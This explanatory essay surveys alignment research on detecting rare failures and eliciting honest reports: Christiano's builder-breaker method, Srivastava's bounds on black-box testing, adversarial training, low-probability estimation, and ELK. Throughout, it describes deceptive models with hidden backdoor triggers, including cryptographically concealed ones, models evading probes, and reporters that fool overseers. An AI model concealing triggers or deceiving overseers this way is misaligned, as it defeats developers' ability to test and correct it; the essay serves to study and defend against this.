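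Christiano proposes a training method and then looks for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. If he finds one, he changes the method or starts again. ARC later described this as a game between a builder and a breaker. This approach holds methods to a much higher standard, but Christiano thinks it could make the search for one easier in some ways. It's often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can work with simple or extreme cases, because the method is supposed to handle those too. A method that survives has a good chance of working on future AIs, even if nobody yet knows what they will look like.

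One of Christiano's stories shows how much he is willing to count as plausible. An AI predicts video by simulating the world in terms of atoms and reading the video file off the simulated computer. The AI's model doesn't help people find out whether somebody has tampered with the camera, since it contains no account of how atoms relate to cameras. The story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the model still didn't help when Christiano replaced the atoms with concepts that were merely alien to people.

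Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that he would find the method hard to apply, because it seemed to him that one could always say the AI might learn some way of thinking that misfires in a situation nobody had considered. Christiano replied that he would start with such a story and then fill in what kind of model the training produced, why it did well in training, and what would lead it to kill people later. If the details contradicted each other, he would drop the story. He agreed that it takes judgement to decide when a story has enough detail. In ordinary algorithm theory, the hard case might be a particular graph, which somebody can write down in full, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world.

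He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Even then, he expected to have at best some convincing arguments and a few years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety, and he expected far more practical work than theoretical work to follow. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on at the same time.

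Christiano thought a failure would probably still turn up "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. Researchers could learn from these what additional facts about the world any working method would have to rely on. He was encouraged that people in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. But he admitted that his own problem was stated far less precisely than theirs.

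Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why the analogy with cryptography hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe hypothetical attacks on a practical system, and that the trouble is mostly that people don't make security a priority. This is some reason to hope that flaws can be found on paper, but little reason to think that a company in a hurry would fix them.

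### Outlasting today's networks

Results that don't depend on what networks learn should also hold if the architecture, the basic design of a network, changes. Today's language models are mostly transformers, and a discovery about how a transformer stores some concept might be useless for another design. Kaj Sotala's hopeful forecast for interpretability depended on developers not continually switching architectures.

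Christiano's record is some evidence that this kind of thinking lasts. In 2016, before transformers existed, he described his best guess at what transformative AI would look like, and when he reread it in 2026 he thought it was a good description of the present. So a description of the problem can outlast a change of architecture, though only a working method would show that a solution can too. Christiano also suspects that AI will change no more before it becomes broadly superhuman than it did over the last ten years, and perhaps less. If so, what researchers learn about current networks may stay useful for long enough, and durability is a weaker reason to do without that knowledge.

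### What gets thrown away

One objection is that a researcher who ignores known structure may turn a solvable problem into an impossible one. A standard example from computer science is the problem of making every condition in a list hold at once, where each condition is something like "A is true or B is false". If no condition mentions more than two variables, a simple algorithm always finds an answer, or shows that there is none, in time proportional to the length of the list. If conditions can mention three, nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try.

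Yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve lists with hundreds of thousands of variables. Their lists have a lot of structure, and the software exploits it. The engineers can do this even though no one has found an algorithm that is fast on every possible list.

Alignment may be like this. The probes that caught Anthropic's sleeper agents worked because those models happened to represent their upcoming misbehaviour in a form that a simple classifier could detect. Nothing guaranteed this, so a researcher using Christiano's method would have rejected the probes without testing them. ARC acknowledges this drawback on its website, saying that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit "important structure in realistic ML models".

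Some people found Christiano's stories unrealistic. He replied that real networks won't simulate atoms or deduce everything from a list of axioms, but that he expects powerful ones to take many similar steps, such as drawing logical conclusions and modelling physics at some level of detail. He doubts that a technique that fails on this simple kind of thinking will succeed on complicated thinking, and he knew of no alignment scheme that worked because a model was complicated. A bigger and messier model is more likely to contain some neurons that people can easily understand, but people are less likely to understand every part of it.

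That last point is persuasive if a method has to certify the whole model, but less so if the aim is to catch a bad model, because a probe needs only one readable sign of trouble. A messy model might be more likely to have such a sign.

When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano's method also lets a researcher restore some structure by adding an assumption about the world that seems to make alignment possible. The researcher can then discard the stories that violate it. One commenter thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to do this. Adding such an assumption seems the natural response to the objection, provided someone then checks whether it is true of real models.

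How much to rely on such an assumption depends on whether anything is acting to make it false. Suppose one method catches 60% of hidden flaws in any model. Another relies on how current models store information, and it catches 95% of flaws in ordinary models but none in models that store information differently. The second method catches more flaws overall unless more than about 37% of models store information differently. If training alone determines how models store information, experiments can help to estimate that percentage. If a model can choose how it stores information, every model with something to hide may store it differently once developers start using the method.

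Christiano's current work keeps the harsh standard but no longer treats the model as opaque. ARC is trying to find mathematical explanations of how networks compute their outputs, and to use them to predict when a network will misbehave. Christiano wants methods that would probably work even if reward-based training always produced models that played the training game. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 25–50% estimate was for a different outcome, finding a strategy that looked sound on paper. He also thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work.

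## What can be established about failures that tests almost never trigger?

Suppose the company that sells the coding model runs a large set of test requests before release, and the model writes sound code every time. The more closely customers' requests resemble the tests, the more reassuring this result is.

If both come from the same source, the company can put a number on the remaining risk. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model that misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability on every request. If we start out thinking that every probability is equally likely, and the model then behaves well on *T* requests, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next *N* is

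$$\frac{N}{T+N+1}$$

After a million clean requests, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 requests and about 50% over the next million. So even in this favourable case, clean tests justify confidence only for a deployment that handles far fewer requests than the tests did.

The coding model with the hidden fault is a worse case because some customers will name the bank far more often than the tests do.

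### Random tests

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint from February, Srivastava (2026) works out how badly such a mismatch can mislead a tester. The model is unsafe on a fraction *e* of test inputs and a larger fraction *d* of deployment inputs. One example is a self-driving car tested in hardly any snow and bought by someone who lives where it always snows.

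For the coding model, suppose the bank's name appears in one test request in 10,000, so *e* is 0.0001. The company then sells a copy to a contractor, and half of the contractor's requests name the bank, so *d* is 0.5. Code without the check has a loss of 1 and sound code has a loss of 0, so the difference, *L*, is 1. The tester wants to estimate the average loss in deployment, which is 0.5 for this model and would be 0 for a sound one.

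Srivastava's lower bound on the tester's error follows in four steps:

1. Compare the faulty model with a sound one that gives the same answers whenever a request doesn't name the bank. Their average losses in deployment differ by *dL*.
2. The tester can distinguish the two models only if some test names the bank. All *m* random tests miss it with probability (1 − *e*)^*m*.
3. When they all miss, the tester has the same evidence about either model and must give the same estimate for both. An estimate below the midpoint of the two losses is wrong by at least *dL*/2 for the faulty model, and one above the midpoint is wrong by at least *dL*/2 for the sound model.
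4. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, an estimate based on tests that all missed will be on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time. The average error is therefore at least half of *dL*/2, multiplied by the chance that all the tests miss.

The error on the worse of the two models can't be smaller than the average, so

$$\text{worst-case error} \;\ge\; \frac{dL}{4}(1-e)^m$$

With 1,000 tests, this comes to 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The bound can be doubled to about 0.23, because any single estimate's errors on the two models add up to at least *dL*, so their average is at least *dL*/2. Guessing 0.25 without running any tests would give an error of 0.25, so the 1,000 tests reduce the error very little.

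More tests do help eventually. The tester has to wait 10,000 tests on average for the bank's name to come up, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{e}$$

A company could easily run 30,000 tests, but if the trigger appeared once in a billion requests, the company would need about three billion tests. The tester also has to notice that the code is bad when the trigger does appear.

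Srivastava constructs a bad case and shows that random testing can't rule it out. The bound doesn't show that trained models often have triggers like this. It also depends on the tester not knowing what requests the model will get in deployment, since a company that had seen the contractor's requests would have tested the model on code for the bank.

### Testers who choose their inputs

A good tester wouldn't draw requests at random. The company could ask for code for each customer on its list, which would expose the fault at once.

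Srivastava has a second bound for adaptive testers, who can submit anything they like and use each answer to choose the next input:

$$\text{worst-case error} \;\ge\; \frac{eL}{4}(1-me)$$

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the first. It is smaller because of how the proof hides the trigger from a tester who can choose inputs based on earlier answers. The proof uses a hash function, which assigns every possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves on inputs whose number is below *e*. Each new input the tester tries has a probability *e* of being a trigger, and the earlier answers don't help the tester find one.

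But this scatters the triggers among the customers' inputs too. Nobody chose those inputs to match the hash function, so on average only a fraction *e* of them are triggers. The faulty and sound models now differ by *eL* in deployment instead of *dL*, and a tester who always answers "zero" is wrong by only 0.0001 on average. (That may still be unacceptable if the failure is a disaster. A model that answers 100 million requests would fail about 10,000 times.)

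A trigger can be rare in tests and common in deployment, even when the tester can choose the inputs, only if somebody uses knowledge the tester lacks to steer the deployment inputs towards it. Srivastava does this with a trapdoor one-way function, which anyone who has it can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the key can calculate a second part to match any first part, so every deployment input can be a trigger and *d* is 1. If each part is a random string of *n* bits, a tester's chance of hitting a match is 2⁻ⁿ per attempt. Cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

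Srivastava acknowledges that the argument fails if the tester can compute the function in the forward direction. The tester could then pick any second part, calculate the first, and submit the pair. So the function has to stay secret inside the model. But a secret password would work just as well against a tester who sees only outputs, and it needs no cryptography. Nobody would guess a random 128-bit password, and the deployer could include it in every request.

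Cryptography matters more once the tester can read the weights. The tester might find a password stored in them, but a model can recognise a password while storing only a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble. Undetectable backdoors build on related ideas.

### What the white-box bound assumes

Srivastava also gives a bound for a white-box tester, who has a probe for detecting triggers. The probe's quality, *g*, is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1. A perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input scores 0.8.

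To estimate the average loss in deployment to within *r*, except with probability *h*, Srivastava says it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{18}{g^2r^2}\ln\frac{12}{h}$$

samples. With *g* = 0.8 and both *r* and *h* set to 0.05, that is about 62,000. The striking thing about the formula is that *e* doesn't appear in it, which makes it look as though access to the internals has solved the problem of rare triggers.

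It hasn't, because this tester also gets something else. The theorem calls for 62,000 inputs from deployment as well as 62,000 from the test distribution. The outside tester in the first bound had no deployment inputs at all. If that tester could run the model on deployment inputs and see the losses, averaging them would be enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, the same standard result that Srivastava uses, the tester would need

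$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/h)}{2r^2}$$

inputs, or about 740. No probe is involved. In this comparison the deployment inputs account for all of the advantage, and access to the internals for none of it.

The printed proof of the white-box bound also looks unsound, so the 62,000 figure shouldn't be relied on. The proof uses the test inputs to measure how much harm the model does on triggers. But 62,000 test inputs would contain only about six triggers, while a probe that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary inputs would raise about 6,200 false alarms. Srivastava's correction for false alarms doesn't account for how rare the triggers are, so for the coding model it would give an average loss of about 0.0005 when the true figure is 0.5.

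A probe could still help a tester who has deployment inputs but can't judge the outputs, perhaps because the flaw is too subtle for reviewers to see. With the same probe, about 1,150 inputs would be enough to estimate how often triggers occur to within 0.05. This part of Srivastava's argument is correct. But correcting the estimate requires the probe's error rates, which have to be measured on known triggers, and a company that had those would already have found the fault.

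If the name of a particular bank triggers a failure and none of 1,000 tests includes that name, a probe has no trigger to flag. To learn about rare failures from a model's internals, a tester has to do more than read the activations from ordinary tests.

### Searching without an input

Developers often address rare failures with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The sleeper agents still responded to their trigger after such training.

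Hubinger uses an example of Christiano's in which finding the input that triggers the failure is close to hopeless. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains those two primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but the developer would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce such an input. Somebody may well publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave.

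Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. The description might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described. Unacceptable behaviour means something like deceiving or resisting the overseer, and doesn't include honest mistakes.

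Christiano set two conditions for this to work. It must be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model doesn't, if there is one. The first condition rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass. Hubinger would rather allow almost any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. The model's penalty is then roughly

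$$\max_s\; P(s)\,P(U\mid s)$$

where *s* is a situation and *U* is unacceptable behaviour. If there is a 1% chance that the factors turn up in deployment, and a 90% chance that the model misbehaves if they do, the penalty is 0.009. An incoherent or absurdly unlikely situation adds almost nothing.

The 90% figure is hard to obtain because nobody can sample inputs that contain the factors, so the overseer has to work out what the model would do by examining its internals. Hubinger accepts that the proposal depends heavily on how good the overseer's transparency tools are, and on whether they still work on a model that is trying to fool them. The developer no longer has to search for an input, but now needs a fairly deep understanding of the network.

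The overseer in this proposal is an enhanced version of the model, with humans involved. It should therefore know about any condition that the model knows about, but a misaligned model might be overseeing itself. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developer already trusts. The overseer could also search through saved versions to find when the bad behaviour first appeared, so that the developer could retrain from just before that point. If each check halved the range, the overseer could find the change among 1,000 saved versions in about ten checks.

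A more direct approach is to search over activations. Suppose that some number inside the coding model is 1 when the request names the bank and 0 otherwise. The adversary can set it to 1 during an ordinary request, see the security check disappear, and train the model to keep the check. Nobody has to know which bank triggers the failure. This is called latent adversarial training, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that it can work even when it is hard to find an input that causes the failure. In principle it could also work on the RSA-2048 model, if the adversary found the internal number that records a successful check.

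An adversary who can set activations freely may create states that no input would produce. A failure found this way might never happen, and training against thousands of such states could make the model worse at its normal tasks.

### Estimating how often a failure happens

Wu and Hilton at ARC set themselves the more modest goal of estimating how likely a failure is. They call this low-probability estimation. Given an exactly specified input distribution, they try to estimate the chance of a particular output, even when that chance is far too small for the output to show up in a random sample.

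Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words, or pieces of Python code that end in a colon. A model counted as "failing" when its top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was one particular token. Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. They then chose tokens whose probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, random sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

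Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution in which the failure is more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If the bank's name normally appears in one request in 10,000, the tester can put it in half of them and count each failure as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 requests drawn this way produce 500 failures, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, the true failure rate.

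The tester has to know which inputs to make more common, and Wu and Hilton used gradients to find them. One of their two methods scored each token separately by how much it raised the model's preference for the target. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that worked only in combination. The random walk did better than the simpler method on the larger models but worse on the smaller ones.

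Unlike importance sampling, activation extrapolation doesn't require the tester to find any inputs that cause the failure. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the failure would occur.

Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of final activations into two parts, chosen to be uncorrelated and to both contribute to the target output. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The real samples will contain about six or seven of each unusual value but almost certainly no input with both. About 43 of the artificial samples will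 have both, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. If the parts aren't independent, though, the estimate could be badly wrong.

In these experiments, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Even so, Wu and Hilton were more interested in activation extrapolation, for two reasons.

Searching for an input that produces a particular output must fail in some cases where estimating that output's probability is easy. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

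The other reason is that a developer could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers can already do. With activation extrapolation, a developer might reduce the chance of a failure that nobody has managed to cause. To catch a deceptive model, the developer could specify a distribution broad enough to give nonzero probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment. The developer would then have to define a catastrophe strictly enough that the model couldn't satisfy the definition by accident.

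This setting is still much simpler than the coding model's, because real requests don't consist of independently drawn tokens and harmful behaviour usually takes more than one token. Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could define "writes buggy code" precisely by asking another language model to judge the output, but the judge's mistakes would then carry over into the estimate.

### Work since 2024

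In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same models and inputs and found the ranking less reliable than it had seemed. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because it had found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates. A developer trying to find those probabilities couldn't make that adjustment.

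Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. They also added their own method, which breaks one very rare event into a series of common ones. The method starts with a population of plausible activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It copies the survivors, changes the copies slightly, raises the threshold for survival and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If half survive each time, 30 rounds are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

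When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation beat it, because it tends to estimate too high. For a developer worried about catastrophes, that might be the better mistake to make. Neither method has to find an input that causes the failure, but some of the activations they count may not correspond to any real input. Parulekar and Liu regard their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, and they haven't shown that the method works on models with more than four layers. (Even the "true" figures are shaky for the rarest tokens. At one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits.)

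Angell and colleagues (2026), whose work Parulekar and Liu summarise, study a setting closer to how people use chatbots. They estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer if it were asked the same question many times. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more frequent, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. This takes far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. But somebody has to choose the question, so the method can't find an unknown trigger.

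The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself moved to simpler networks and a more ambitious goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how it reorganised its work in 2025 around doing better than random sampling at understanding what networks output. This work is based on the "matching sampling principle". Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents it as a conjecture that whatever we can estimate by sampling, we should be able to estimate at least as well by working through the network's structure. If the broadest form of this is right, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

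The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Their method starts from a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network.

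If the two inputs to the single unit with weights 2 and −1 are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's output also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2² + (−1)² = 5. The chance that the output exceeds 10 is then about four in a million, which we can calculate from the weights without running any tests. In a deeper network, the output of each layer no longer follows an exact bell curve, so Wu and colleagues track cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's mean, its spread and how it departs from a bell curve.

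On networks with 256 units per layer, the best methods had an average squared error about 1,000 times smaller than random sampling's with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the more elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The methods did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. For probabilities that small, random sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

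Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer can use gradient descent to reduce it. This could make a dangerous event less likely even if it had never come up in training. ARC hopes eventually to estimate the frequency of catastrophes this way and train a model until the estimate is low enough. So far, Wu and colleagues have successfully used this method to train one tiny network to imitate another, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect this is because their method is reliable only for networks with random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

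That is a serious limitation, because the concern is about trained networks, not random ones. ARC has started a public contest to improve the estimates, but it also uses random MLPs. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder. They think finding the structure will probably require a record of the training or, if someone designed the network to defeat the method, a record of how that person chose the weights. A developer can keep a record of the training, but an adversary has no reason to reveal how they chose the weights.

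## If every activation can be read, why is an honest report still hard to get?

An estimate of how often the coding model leaves out its security check is useful only if someone can tell when the check is missing. If the flaw is too subtle for reviewers to notice, the developer has to find out from the model, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

In 2016, Paul Christiano posed an earlier version of this problem, which he called informed oversight. An overseer scores the work of an AI that is less capable than the overseer but knows more about how it did the work. Suppose the AI has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. Even an overseer who is a far better critic may miss this, because ruling out copying could mean checking a whole library. If the overseer scores only the finished story, training rewards well-hidden copying. The overseer could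 look inside the AI for traces of the book, but would have to know what such traces look like. In ELK, the overseer still has access to the AI's internals but is no longer assumed to be more capable than the AI.

### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Their SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that its owner doesn't know how to operate. The AI that runs it contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video. Many of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some of them protect the diamond, but others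 might swap it for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on staying ahead of a system that was searching for ways to fool them. They looked for a way to extract the information the predictor already had. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a robber has fitted a screen, its calculations must take the screen into account. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

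The reporter must never give an answer when the model unambiguously knows a better one, however training has shaped the model's internals. Training the model with a reporter must also require only slightly more resources than training it without one. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows". They look for a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and explains why the model's predictions are correct.

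### Two reporters with the same score

In one of their examples, a predictor stores what is at each position in space, while the human thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Suppose the space is a room with 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 positions. The predictor stores the contents of each position, including the top of the pedestal, and the picture the camera will record. The human asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

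One possible reporter looks up the pedestal's position and answers "yes" if the predictor represents a diamond there. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator. Another reporter, the human simulator, ignores the positions and works out what a person who saw the predicted picture would believe.

| What happens | Stored at the pedestal's position | Predicted picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
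|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Nothing | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Nothing | Crooked photograph | No | No |
| A robber fits a perfect screen and takes the diamond | Nothing | Diamond | No | Yes |

The developer can train on the first three cases, because anyone watching the video knows the right answer. Both reporters score perfectly on them, so gradient descent could produce either one. The reporters disagree only about the perfect screen, and a person labelling that case from the video would write "yes".

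Labelling mistakes make an honest report even harder to get. If ten of 10,000 training videos fooled the labellers, the direct translator would be marked wrong on ten answers and the human simulator on none. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside and assume perfect labels, since the problem is hard enough with them.

We know which number describes the pedestal only because the example labels it. A developer who opened a real predictor would find a huge number of unlabelled values. With full access, a reporter can reach the fact about the diamond somewhere among them, which is more than an outside tester has. But "read this position" and "read the picture and guess what a person would think" fit the labelled cases equally well, and the developer can't tell from access alone which is the right translation.

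### Better answers to train on

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes methods and a breaker tries to defeat them. To defeat a proposal, the breaker has to describe a case in which the model understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer, even though it knows the answer is wrong. Most of their cases deliberately simplify by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities.

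The builder's opening proposal is to train on easy questions and hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. The human simulator defeats it.

Next, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer thinks of three others, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would now be penalized, while the direct translator would not.

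But a reporter could imitate a more diligent observer who checks all 100. It would score as well as the direct translator on any test a human operator could devise, but would still miss an attack that relied on facts about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder tries to use AI assistants to teach the humans who write the labels. The assistants could run experiments, propose theories and explain them until those humans understand whatever the predictor understands. Christiano and colleagues assume the assistants would be honest, though there are serious doubts about that. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than science would need. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than an AI that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. Only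 a small amount of extra compute is available for training, so the humans might understand less than the predictor. A reporter that imitated the best-informed human this compute could produce would then pass every check and miss any attack that this human couldn't understand.

Imitative generalization, a speculative proposal, would try to skip the science and have people adopt the predictor's way of thinking directly. A computer would search through possible changes to the humans' picture of the world for the one that lets them predict the videos best. If the search works as well as gradient descent, the humans end up knowing as much as the predictor. But the best picture for predicting videos might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". The humans would then predict every pixel correctly but not know how to label the diamond.

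Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents the world as made of. They compare it to being handed the code for a simulation of our universe, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Within a few years we might find the part of the code that corresponds to a diamond, and the match might be obvious once we saw it. They weren't satisfied with that hope, because they wanted to say how someone would recognise the correct match in any model.

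### Penalties that depend on the internals

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, the developer can still compare how they work. This is something that only a developer with access to the internals can do. Training would minimise

$$L(r)+\lambda R(r)$$

where *L* is the error of reporter *r* on the training questions, *R* is a penalty for some feature of its workings, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With perfect labels, *L* is zero for both reporters. Any positive λ then selects whichever has the smaller penalty, so the builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

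Complexity is a natural candidate for distinguishing the human simulator from the direct translator. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the person's. In the small vault, the dictionary's entry for the pedestal is a single position.

But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, while the model of the person stays the same size. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing the human takes a billion bits and the dictionary takes a million when the predictor represents the world as solid objects. If moving from objects to molecules makes the dictionary 100 times longer, and moving from molecules to atoms does so again, it reaches ten billion bits and the penalty favors the human simulator. Physics has a limited number of such layers, but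 Christiano and colleagues expect that other kinds of mismatch could also make the dictionary long.

A penalty on computation time seems more promising, because the human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty could still favor the human simulator if a predictor with 10¹³ variables needs a lot of translating and the human reasoning isn't very hard on the questions used in training. Impossibly hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, wouldn't help because neither reporter could answer them. The breaker's case is weaker here than in the earlier rounds, and Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that cleverly chosen questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

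The builder can also use the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps. At step 40 it computes that a robber will tamper with the camera, at step 60 that the diamond will be gone, and at step 100 what the picture will look like. The direct translator can answer at step 60, but the human simulator needs the picture from step 100. So the developer penalises reporters that depend on "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late.

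The breaker replies with a very competent robber, who steals the diamond only after tampering with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice. By step 40 it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it detects that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. This shortcut is just as accurate on the training questions, where people are always right. It answers 20 steps before the direct translator, but it also answers "yes" when the robber has stolen the diamond.

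A stranger proposal penalises a reporter for working with too many different predictors. If we shuffled the 1,000 positions in the vault, the direct translator would give nonsensical answers, but the human simulator would still work, since it needs only the picture. The penalty might be the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by first checking that it has the predictor it expects, and answering with gibberish if it doesn't. This check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of many atoms obeying the same few laws might be.

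Finally, the developer can compare answers across inputs. Suppose two robberies are nearly identical, but a person would notice only one of them. If the reporter mentions a theft in only one case, it looks suspicious. But the reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent without translating, and this might again take less work. Christiano and colleagues call that argument "very far from watertight".

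None of the penalties works in every case the authors considered, but several make the bad reporter's job harder, and the authors thought combinations might succeed. In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance that progress within a year would change their picture of the problem.

### Classifiers that behave identically

In 2024 Sam Marks, one of the critics of Pope and Belrose's essay, proposed a simpler problem with the same central difficulty. Someone has two classifiers that give the same answers on all the available data, but for different reasons, and has to work out which one uses the intended reason. More tests on the same data can't help, so the person has to examine the classifiers' internals.

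Marks and colleagues built such a case from short biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could have learned either profession or gender. They used an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's activations into features, and a person looked at which inputs activated each feature. After they removed the features that seemed to be about gender, the classifier relied mostly on profession, even though they had used no examples of female professors or male nurses to correct it.

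This is encouraging for ELK because it shows that a developer can sometimes choose between two explanations of the same behaviour without labels that distinguish them. But the method worked because a person could look at a feature and recognise that it represented gender. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the model's features might not correspond to anything the person has a word for.

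### Explanations that nobody has to read

ARC, where Christiano and Xu wrote the ELK report, then looked for a method that wouldn't need a person to recognise anything. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed one candidate, mechanistic anomaly detection. A developer would collect situations in which the model's behaviour is trustworthy and find an explanation for that behaviour. An algorithm would then check whether the explanation also accounts for the model's output on each new input.

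In the vault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a perfect image of the diamond, the predicted video looks the same but for a different reason. The developer could reject the plan because of that change, without ever finding the variable that represents the diamond.

The explanation has to be precise enough for an algorithm to use, but it can't be a proof, because nobody expects to prove much about a large network. In 2022, ARC proposed formalising the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they can't prove something. Such an argument treats quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection.

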